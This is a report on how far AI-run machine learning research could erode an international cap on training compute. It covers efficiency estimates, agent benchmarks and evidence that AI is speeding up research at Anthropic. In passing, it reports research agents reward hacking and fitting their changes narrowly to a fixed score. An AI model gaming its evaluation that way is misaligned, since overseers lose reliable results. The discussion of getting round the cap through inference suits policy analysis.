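# Restricting AI-run machine learning research under a limit on training compute

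## Why would a limit on training leave AI-run research open?

The AI models behind today's chatbots and coding agents consist of very large sets of numbers called weights, which developers set through training. During training, chips run the model over an enormous body of text, compare its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjust the weights to improve later predictions. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. A developer trains a model once, at great expense, and users then run it millions of times at little cost per run.

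Engineers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. The largest runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and the computation used to train the biggest models has grown about fivefold a year.

A compute cap is a legal limit on the total computation that anyone may use to train an AI model. Governments that wanted to stop AI from becoming more capable might well start with one, because training a leading model takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. A few factories make nearly all of these chips, and inspectors can count them.

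But AI progress also depends on algorithms and data, which a cap on training compute does not limit. Algorithmic efficiency, the capability a training method yields for a given amount of computation, has been rising for years. Anson Ho gives an example in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 essay for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b does substantially better than the much older GPT-3 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, although both took about the same compute to train. Ho prefers to call these gains "software progress", since better data may account for more of them than better algorithms.

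### A draft agreement with numbers in it

No international compute cap is in force, but Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a detailed draft with full treaty text in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It is a good test case because it gives specific figures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects AI far smarter than people to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries would join.

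The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval, and inspectors monitor them. Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no approval. MIRI's *Summary* also lists a ban on post-training above 10^23 FLOP. Post-training is the later stage in which developers refine a model that has already learned from its main body of text.

The chip rules support the training limit. Owners must move any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into a registered facility, where inspectors can check its use. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI likens them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in training, so 16 of them at half speed would take about two weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP and about four years to reach 10^24. A cluster small enough to stay unregistered is therefore too slow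 to break the ban quickly, at least while the ban's threshold stays the same.

People could go on using existing models, including ones that nobody could lawfully train again by the same methods. The draft agreement targets new training, and much of the inspectors' work would be distinguishing it from the use of existing models. Even DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, exceed the limit, having taken about 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The largest training runs used a hundred times the limit.

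Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for this does not yet exist. The leading companies have begun to discuss something looser. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed on OpenAI's behalf that developers compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and use it to inform shared safety standards. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, the later training by trial and reward that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

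A small piece of evidence suggests that holding one quantity fixed can slow AI progress without stopping it. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov compared downloadable reasoning models with equal perplexity, meaning that their underlying text prediction was equally good. Their score on a composite capability index still rose about half as fast as the score of the best downloadable models (52%, with an interval from 35% to 75%). Perplexity is a different quantity from training compute, and Ivanov doubts that the figure carries over neatly to a world with a real limit.

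### Effective compute

Researchers put the contribution of better methods into the same units as the contribution of more chips. Suppose a new method reaches a given level of capability with a third of the computation. A run that uses the new method is then worth three runs of the same size by the old one. If efficiency multiplies by a factor g each year, then after t years

**effective compute = physical compute × g^t**

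At g = 3, a run at the 10^24 FLOP cap after three years would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger (3 × 3 × 3), or 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, using the methods available when the agreement began. Developers could make this gain without breaking a rule or buying a chip.

The same arithmetic applies to hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 10,000 H100s in 2022 and only about 1,000 two years later. Under the MIRI draft, 16 unregistered H100s would do the work of 432 after three years. Scher and colleagues argue that if the trend continued, ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that anyone could or should monitor those.

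Regulators could lower the cap to keep up, and the draft lets its technical body do so. Holding effective compute constant for three years at g = 3 would mean lowering the ban threshold from 10^24 to about 3.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is not far above the level at which training now requires approval.

Without a cap, efficiency, hardware and investment all grow at once. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies their growth rates and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. A cap stops the growth in physical compute per run but does not restrict efficiency gains.

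The formula also implicitly assumes that a gain in efficiency is the same factor at every size of run, which *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls "scale-free" progress. There is decent evidence that some of the largest gains differed with the size of the run.

### How large is g?

The figure of 3 is the central estimate from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* summarises. They fitted a statistical model to the performance of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, and considered only pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. With updated data, the 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 64.

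Most later estimates are higher. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues (2025) put the rate at about 6× a year by their main method. A more direct method, which they called quite unreliable, gave anything from 2× to 400×, with a median near 10×. Scher (2025) still relied on that direct method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For a series of capability levels, he found the least compute, in FLOP, that any model had needed to reach each level by each date between 2023 and 2025, and measured how fast it fell. The median across levels was 16× a year and a weighted average was about 60×. His overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Ho's best guess in 2026 was 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

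The newest pooled figure goes the other way. In October, Tadepalli (2026) estimated about 2.5 a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5, in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. He was studying a slightly different quantity, how fast the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance falls, and used three training-side estimates mainly as a check. He also notes that the published sources differ by an order of magnitude.

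The estimates disagree so much partly because there is little data. Companies rarely publish their training compute, so a trend line may rest on two or three models. Ho cites an absurd case. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the compute, which implies a yearly improvement of 5^12, or about 244 million times. Scher's results had outliers too, and a commenter on his post argued that the spread showed the method does not work. Scher answered that even the low end of his range was mostly above 3, and that dropping the suspect models barely changed the median.

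The estimates also count different things. Some leave out post-training, and most include unstated gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tried to measure the gains from data and model recipes separately. They trained small models on every combination of one year's published recipe and one year's public data, from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times more efficient. If these gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year, well below the usual estimates. But the experiment covered only pretraining, with small models and public recipes.

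The size of training runs also matters because the benefit of a better algorithm can depend on it. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) retrained older and newer designs and found that the advantage of the newer ones grows with scale. The transformer, the design behind current language models, beat its predecessor by a factor of 6.3 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. That change accounts for 72% of the gain they estimated at 2023 scales (counted in logarithms), and a better balance between model size and quantity of data accounts for most of the rest. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique might reduce the compute needed by 10% at 10^20 FLOP but make training four times as efficient at 10^25. If much of the historical g came from running a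 few good ideas at ever larger scale, a cap that freezes scale would shrink g as well. The size of this effect is uncertain because Gundlach and colleagues ran nothing above 10^18 FLOP and extrapolated the rest.

Scher distinguishes between catching up and moving the frontier, and this is the distinction that matters most for a cap. Catching up means using less compute to reach a level that some model has already reached. It is easier, partly because the stronger model can write training data for the weaker one. Ho points out that this reduces the compute needed for known capabilities but doesn't give access to new ones. Both kinds of progress matter under the MIRI draft. The high estimates bear on how soon a lawful run could reproduce today's best models, but the lower estimates are a safer guide to how soon one could surpass them.

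Scher's own check shows how quickly models trained with less compute can catch up. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a Chinese model from 2025, used about a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, released seven and a half months earlier, and outperformed it. The older model's training compute was well above 10^24 FLOP, while the newer model's was just below that level.

| Assumed g per year | Source of the figure | Worth of a run at the cap after three years | Years until it equals a 10^26 FLOP run |
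|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | Tadepalli, pooled estimate | 16 times | 5.0 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 27 times | 4.2 |
| 6 | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 216 times | 2.6 |
| 10 | Ho, best guess in 2026 | 1,000 times | 2.0 |
| 20 | Scher, overall guess | 8,000 times | 1.5 |
| 60 | Scher, weighted average | 216,000 times | 1.1 |

The last two columns apply the formula and assume that each rate would stay the same under a cap, though nobody knows whether it would. All of these rates may also be out of date. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyzes the perplexity figures that OpenAI published in November and finds that the logarithm of perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More compute and better methods both lower perplexity, so this finding doesn't give a value for g, but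 it is a reason to distrust any figure based on models from before 2026.

### If AI does the research

Most of these rates come from years when people did nearly all of the research. If AI systems doubled the pace of research, each calendar year would bring two years' worth of progress, and the exponent would double. Three years at g = 3 would then give 3^6, or 729, instead of 27, and a run at the cap would be equivalent to about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. To offset that, regulators would have to lower the ban to about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP, far below the point at which the draft now requires any notice.

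The doubling is an assumption chosen for easy arithmetic. The best evidence on the real figure comes from inside the companies, and little of it is public. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) inferred from this assessment that AI labour had already sped things up roughly twofold. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts the gain in engineering at 1.6 times but the gain in overall AI progress at only 1.15 to 1.2, because engineering is one part of the work and experiments need chips as well as labour. With 1.2 instead of 2, the multiplier after three years is about 52. Both estimates also describe companies that could train as large a model as they could afford.

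Whatever the true figure, a cap on training does not restrict the research behind it. An AI system that reads papers, proposes a change to a training method, writes the code and interprets the result is doing inference, which the MIRI draft's training limits do not cover. Testing the change takes training, but often very little. Patel and Han's largest runs used a thousandth of the computation at which the draft starts requiring approval.

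Inference is also much harder to restrict than training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train, while a single cluster of a few chips can run it. A model able to automate AI research could therefore drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Barnett, who also works at MIRI, would permit inference on existing systems because he considers them not catastrophically dangerous. But he defines that term to include any system that can substantially help build a dangerous successor.

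Scher and colleagues' 2025 draft restricts some research on algorithms because better algorithms would weaken a cap on training compute. But they designed it to take effect before anyone had trained an AI that could substantially automate AI development. Once such an AI exists, they wrote, governments would have to control inference as well as training, by more invasive means. Until governments did so, AIs running on registered chips could legally develop methods that weaken the cap. Some of those methods would also reduce the compute needed for inference, so the same chips could run more AI researchers.

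## What efficiency research can existing AI models already do?

Most work on training efficiency repeats a short cycle. A researcher proposes a change to the training program, such as a new way of connecting the model's layers or a different learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), and codes it. The researcher then trains a small model with the change, measures how well the model predicts unseen text, keeps the change only if the result beats the previous best, and tries another.

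AI agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs by themselves over many steps, can now run this whole cycle without help. They are very good at writing, running and measuring experiments. Their proposals are weaker, and many are small adjustments to the program they start from. It is still mostly people who choose the problem, decide how to measure success and judge which results to trust. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, describes the remaining advantage of the company's researchers in much the same terms.

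### Nine targets and ten-minute training runs

In *Auto-Research Arena*, Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave agents a working program that trains a small language model and asked them to make it more efficient in nine ways. The program, which comes from an earlier project by Andrej Karpathy, trains a model of 50 million weights for ten minutes on a single Nvidia A100, the generation of chip before the H100.

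Each search tried to improve one measure, such as training time, in at most 100 experiments. The agent could change the design of the model, the rule that updates its weights, the training schedule or the code that runs the finished model. A result counted only if the new model stayed within limits on other resources and predicted unseen text well enough, so an agent could not succeed by training a useless model that saved memory.

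Chen and colleagues ran the searches with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using six harnesses for each. A harness is the ordinary software around a model that controls what the model sees and remembers, and which result it builds on. For comparison, they ran TPE, a statistical method that uses no language model and only adjusts preset numbers such as the learning rate.

| Target | Starting program | Best with Opus 5 | Best with GPT-6 Astra | TPE |
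|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model size (million weights) | 50.3 | 13.2 | 15.3 | 26.4 |
| Training data (million tokens, or word fragments) | 399 | 152 | 160 | 388 |
| Number of weight updates | 761 | 267 | 302 | 753 |
| Training time (seconds) | 600 | 210 | 240 | 510 |
| Training compute (million FLOP per token) | 239 | 52 | 67 | 100 |
| Peak memory in training (GiB) | 44.0 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 5.9 |
| Memory per user request (KiB) | 33,790 | 1 | 52 | 17,790 |
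| Delay in generating text (milliseconds) | 465 | 50 | 63 | 231 |
| Delay with a long prompt (milliseconds) | 642 | 29 | 47 | 295 |

With Opus 5, the best searches cut training time by a factor of 2.9 and training data by a factor of 2.6. These figures come from separate searches, so no single program achieved them together. TPE, an algorithm that only tunes settings, hardly reduced the data at all, which suggests that the agents did more than adjust settings.

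The agents' changes do look like research ideas. Chen and colleagues list 32 distinct findings, 20 of which the searches adopted as improvements. For example, agents shrank the model by replacing eight different blocks of weights with one block applied eight times in a row, and each pass had its own learned scaling factor. Human researchers had recently worked on much the same idea, and many of the other findings resemble published work, though often with a different mechanism. Chen and colleagues do not claim that the findings are scientifically new.

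The simplest software around the model worked well. This harness tries one change at a time and keeps it if it helps. It ranked second overall with both models, and with Opus 5 it found the best result for both training time and training data.

The searches also used far less compute than any proposed limit. The starting program uses 239 million FLOP per token on 399 million tokens, or about 10^17 FLOP per run, so a search of 100 such runs takes about 10^19 FLOP. The MIRI draft starts requiring approval at 10^22 FLOP. About a thousand complete searches would fit under that threshold, even if inspectors added all the runs together.

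### What the savings are worth

The factors of 2.9 and 2.6 probably overstate the savings. Chen and colleagues set the required quality slightly below that of the starting program, so that agents would have room to change its structure. The starting program's 600 seconds and 399 million tokens are for its full run, which continued after it had passed the required quality. Some of the saving therefore comes from stopping at a lower quality.

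Small changes to the required quality can considerably affect how far a search shrinks the model. Chen and colleagues measured quality in bits per byte, where lower means better prediction, and normally required a score below 1.05. In a side experiment with 30 runs per search, the simplest harness shrank the model to 18.9 million weights under that requirement, 26.5 million under a requirement of 1.02, and 0.7 million under a very lax requirement of 2.0. Every run used the same random seed, so luck may account for part of the winning margins.

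Results were mixed in a longer test. Chen and colleagues took six winning programs, two each from the searches on time, data and weight updates, and trained them for an hour with no further changes. After half an hour, all six were ahead of the starting program, having matched its quality with 28% to 43% less of the resource their search targeted. After the full hour, all six had fallen behind it. The starting program scored 0.930 and the best of the six scored 0.937 (lower is better). At least two of the programs had cut their learning rate to almost nothing before the half-hour mark, so they learned little afterwards. A researcher could probably fix that easily, but it shows how closely the agents had fitted their programs to a ten-minute test.

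The agents' ideas held up better than their programs. In a second follow-up, an agent with access to the findings from all the earlier searches wrote a program aimed purely at quality, with an hour of training. The resulting model was the same size as the original and scored 0.911 against 0.930. Its training loss, the error that training tries to reduce, was 2.8% lower for the same compute and 4.9% lower for the same data. Loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a reduction of a few percent is useful. This is the study's best evidence that agents found real improvements in method, though the gains are much smaller than those in the table.

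An hour on one chip is a very small run, so the Arena experiments cannot show whether gains like these hold at the scale of a leading model.

### Better settings or better algorithms?

Agents can raise a score without improving how a model learns, for example by training for longer, choosing a better learning rate or keeping the best of several saved versions. These gains may not carry over to the next run. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them from gains that come from changing the training algorithm itself.

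Chi and colleagues collected ten published research codebases, each with a different kind of training algorithm. One teaches a model to write code, another trains a model to play a puzzle game by trial and reward, and another removes weights from a trained model in a way meant to preserve its abilities. For each one, an agent had four hours with one Nvidia B300, a newer and faster chip, to improve the algorithm. The researchers then ran the agent's code from scratch for up to twelve hours and scored the resulting model on a test the agent could not use while working.

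All ten tasks share one scale, on which 0.1 means that the agent's version did as well as the original code under the same conditions, and 1.0 means a perfect result. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts the agent scored below 0.1, which means it produced something worse than the original code, or nothing usable.

That is a poor result, but the scale is harsh because a perfect score can require a small model to solve every problem in a hard coding test, which may be impossible with any training method. Chi and colleagues didn't ask human researchers to try the same tasks in the same four hours, so nobody knows what a good human score would be. Their study, from August, also used GPT-5.6, while the Arena used GPT-6 Astra.

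Results varied a lot around the average. On the puzzle game, several agents raised the success rate from 17% to 100%. They generated many game boards, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model on these answers before, or instead of, letting it learn by trial. This method works very well when a program can calculate the best move, but programs can't calculate the best answer for most of what a leading model has to learn. On the task of removing weights, agents cut the model's perplexity from 53 to about 13. On the coding task, almost nothing worked. The best of 29 configurations went from 12.7% to 13.8%.

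Chi and colleagues then had a language model classify what each submission had changed. Of the 263 with an identifiable change, 141 changed only aspects of the training run, such as its length, its settings or which saved version to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, for instance by rewriting the quantity that training minimises. These averaged 0.226, and the rest averaged 0.126. Stronger models were more likely to attempt such changes, so the gap is partly due to differences between models.

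Agents also did better when they reasoned more. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. Limited reasoning therefore explains some of the weakness in the overall average. More reasoning adds little cost, since using the models cost $5,334 for the entire study, excluding the chips that trained and scored the results.

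Agents did worse in an older study of Karpathy's original setup, cited by Chi and colleagues. The only goal in that setup is to reduce the model's error in a fixed time. The agents' changes resembled a search over settings, and the agents lost to TPE, which came last in the Arena. The two results don't strictly conflict, because the Arena has nine targets and rewards structural changes that TPE cannot make. Newer models may also explain part of the difference.

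### An agent that rewrites its own code

Some improvements need no change to a model's weights. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) worked only on the harness. In their system, AIDE², a research agent tries to improve pieces of code, including machine learning programs, within a fixed budget. A second agent rewrites the first agent's code, tests the new version on the same set of tasks and keeps it if its score on hidden data goes up.

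Srikanth and colleagues at Weco AI let the system run for eight days. The upper agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven, which raised the research agent's score from 0.703 to 0.778. A research agent that the company had spent two years building by hand scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more runs of the experiment also made progress, with two and four accepted rewrites.

The gains carried over to new tasks. The final version matched or beat the company's own agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, a subject absent from the tasks used for selection. It also did less reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score is supposed to reward. On a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the company's hand-built agent.

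"Recursive self-improvement" is a strong name for this. The agent that did the rewriting stayed the same throughout the main run, and the accepted rewrites came at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, with no sign of speeding up. Srikanth and colleagues also tried having one of the improved agents do the rewriting. It found further improvements, but they could not tell whether it was better at rewriting than the hand-built agent. The experiment therefore shows improvements that build on one another, but not that each improvement makes the next one easier, which is what people worry about.

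The result still poses a difficulty for a compute cap, because neither of the models involved (Claude Opus 4.7 at the upper level, Gemini 3 Flash at the lower) received any new training. A regulator who counted only training compute for those models would have recorded no activity, even though the research agent became better than one that engineers had refined for two years.

### What Anthropic has measured

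AI companies can test their models, including ones the public cannot use, on their own research and with more chips than outside researchers have. *When AI builds itself* includes results from several such tests.

As a standard test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

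The figure of 52 depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison with the human result is more informative, since both start from the same code. The test also measures speed, and code can run faster by using the chip more efficiently while performing the same number of operations. Such a gain saves time and money but doesn't help get around a limit counted in FLOP.

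Anthropic also tested how well Claude chooses the next step in a project, which is closer to what people mean by research judgement. Its staff reviewed real sessions of researchers working with Claude on open-ended problems and picked out 129 moments where the researcher had taken a wrong turn. They showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

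The researchers had gone wrong in all 129 cases, so a 64% win rate doesn't mean the model has better judgement than they do. When Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the human's next step had been good, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. The improvement over five months is useful, but the win rate itself is hard to interpret, and a Claude model did the judging.

The most ambitious example is a complete research project. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. Success was measured by how much of the gap they recovered between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. The agents recovered 97% of the gap, compared with about 23% for two human researchers who worked for about a week.

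The agents worked for a total of 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the two people, and used about $18,000 of compute. They came up with the hypotheses and designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule. The resulting method did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The Arena's one-hour runs had the same weakness. Agents that can try hundreds of changes against a fixed score will find whatever raises that score, and some of those changes work only in the setting where they were found.

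### How much faster do the researchers work?

Anthropic's staff use these abilities. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, and in the second quarter of the year a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research employees, the median respondent estimated that they could produce about four times as much with Mythos Preview as with no AI. Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity and that the fourfold figure is probably somewhat high.

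There are good reasons to distrust such polls. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic staff, which the company had used in its February risk report to argue that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR considered the survey weak evidence either way because it was small and its questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In its own survey, METR (2026) asked people separately about the speed and the value of their work. The median reported increase was 3 times for speed but only 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how METR worded the value question.

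Kwa, a researcher at METR, used the code figure in July to argue that if engineers produce eight times as much code, then under standard economic assumptions coding agents alone must have made them more than twice as productive. In a simple model, coding used to take half of an engineer's time, and each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work to be useful. Even if coding took no time, the engineer could do only twice as much of the other work, and so could use only twice as much code. An eightfold rise doesn't fit this model, so either extra code can replace some of the other work, as Kwa's estimate requires, or much of the extra code has little value. Others at METR disagree with Kwa. Anthropic says its staff now use Claude for tools and clean-up work that nobody would otherwise have done, which fits the second explanation at least in part.

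A controlled experiment would be better evidence than polls or counts of code, and there is now a small one. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to one of two Claude models. Each participant had eight hours of active work to make the same training script run faster. People with Fable 5, a model from June 2026, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared two AI models, so the gain over working without AI is presumably larger. But making a script run faster is the kind of task AI does best.

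### Tasks that nobody can score automatically

METR's November report confirms that models' performance depends heavily on the kind of task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) rates models by their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the number of hours a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's original figures showed the horizon doubling every four months. The update adds tasks that take people far longer, and gains have continued on tasks whose answers a program can check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

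METR also included tasks that call for judgement, and the models did much worse on these. In one, the models had to design new tests of AI ability for METR's researchers. METR's staff found none of the tests useful, Newsroom America reports. In another, the models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. One likely reason is that developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which is easy to apply where a program can check the answer. It is hard to apply where success is vague or takes months to show, and both are especially true of choosing a new research direction.

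Even in programming, a passing score can mislead. In March, METR's *Notes* reported on code that recent AI agents had written for a well-known benchmark of software repairs. The people who maintain the software would have rejected about half of the code that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

This weakness may matter less in efficiency research than elsewhere. The aim is to improve a number, such as the compute needed to reach a given loss, which a program can measure in minutes on a small model. Agents are good at using this kind of feedback. Judgement is still needed to decide which small-scale results deserve a large-scale test, and to notice when a whole line of work has stopped producing gains. Favaro and Clark argue that even this may not limit progress for long, because most progress in AI comes from steady trial and error and the biggest ideas arrive years apart. They work for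 a company that sells the models, but their argument is reasonable and consistent with the Arena's results.

### Has AI progress as a whole sped up?

If agents are this useful for research, companies' models should be improving faster. The evidence on whether they are has changed in the last few months.

As of August 2026, Epoch AI had found no speed-up in overall AI capability growth that would suggest AI was now driving that growth. Its earlier analysis had found a clear acceleration in several measures of capability, but those measures leaned towards programming and mathematics. The acceleration also seemed to start in 2024, before agents could do much research, with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

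METR's newer assessment of Anthropic, published in November, points the other way. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and conducted about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The public part of the evidence comes from Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

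With models from all developers included, the figure drops to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than competitors' models. Whether unreleased models are included also matters. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Mythos and otherwise no change in pace, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Lack of access to those models could also explain why Epoch AI, working from outside the companies, saw no change in pace in August.

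More chips, more staff and better data would also raise the index, so a faster pace doesn't have to come from AI-run research. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this would mean a speed-up of about 1.7 times from AI alone. They had not expected such a large effect so early, and moved their forecasts to earlier dates because of it. The 1.7 estimate is well above the 1.15 to 1.2 in *My picture of the present in AI*.

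Anthropic's own published estimates have been rising towards the same level. In its August risk report, the company acknowledged a considerable speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's main indicators. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the safety document published with the model).

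Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to these numbers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

Anthropic has also begun to hold back this ability from its customers. The June system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, quoted in Willison (2026), describes new measures to make Claude less effective on requests about developing leading language models, including work on pretraining software and AI chip design. Anthropic's stated reason is that recent models can accelerate their own development. Outside tests of Fable 5 on such work may therefore understate what Anthropic's researchers can do with their own version.

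The redactions make it hard for outsiders to judge how reliable METR's estimate is. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, which left its own staff and Anthropic's researchers quite uncertain. Still, the estimate roughly agrees with Anthropic's indicators, and the recent sharp fall in perplexity at OpenAI also suggests that something has changed in 2026. On balance, it seems likely that AI is now speeding up research at Anthropic by well over 20%, and quite possibly by more than 50%.

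The benchmarks and the company figures reflect different working conditions. In the benchmarks, agents worked alone on a fixed goal with one chip. At Anthropic, they work with leading researchers who choose the goals, have very large numbers of chips for experiments and can test a promising idea in a full-sized training run.

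## How far could that research go while large training runs are forbidden?

Under a compute cap, Anthropic's researchers could no longer do the full-sized training runs that show whether an idea works on a leading model. They would keep their AI agents and most of their chips. Progress would depend on how much they can learn from small runs and how much extra AI labour helps when experiments are scarce.

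Researchers need experiments because they cannot reliably predict from theory which changes to a training method will help. In 2024 OpenAI used about 90% of its research and development compute for experiments and 10% for final training runs, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Chinese companies seem to divide their compute similarly.

Small experiments are enough when a gain doesn't depend on scale. But many ideas that help in small runs stop helping in larger ones. The Arena's ten-minute programs fell behind when they ran for an hour. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who worked on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the many ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other ideas help only in large models. Ho suspects that the training behind today's reasoning models would have done little for GPT-2.

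### What past ideas cost to test

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open-weight models of 2024. For each one, he estimated the total computation used by all the models trained for the paper that introduced it, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. By his estimate, the experiments in the transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, which a single H100 could now perform in a little over a day.

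Of the 36 innovations, 18 took less than 10^21 FLOP, roughly what it took to train GPT-2. About half needed no more than eight H100s. Nine took almost no computation, mostly because they are faster ways of doing the same arithmetic, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Barnett concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

The dates in his table make that conclusion less certain. None of the 18 innovations that needed little compute dates from 2024, but eight of the others do, and seven of those eight took more than 6 × 10^22 FLOP. Among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount needed grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued, the median for these innovations would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

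Some of this growth probably happened because researchers had more chips and ran bigger experiments with them, so it doesn't prove that good ideas now require so much compute. Barnett expects that if chips were scarce, researchers would run smaller experiments, stop bad ones earlier and look for different kinds of ideas.

### One unregistered cluster for a year

Real training typically uses about 40% of a chip's full speed. In a year, or about 3.15 × 10^7 seconds, the 16 H100s that the MIRI draft leaves unregistered could therefore supply

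**16 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP per year**

That would be enough for about 200 projects of 10^21 FLOP each, but for very few of the more recent kind, as the figures in Barnett's table show.

| Innovation | What it does | Year | FLOP for its experiments | Such projects per cluster-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
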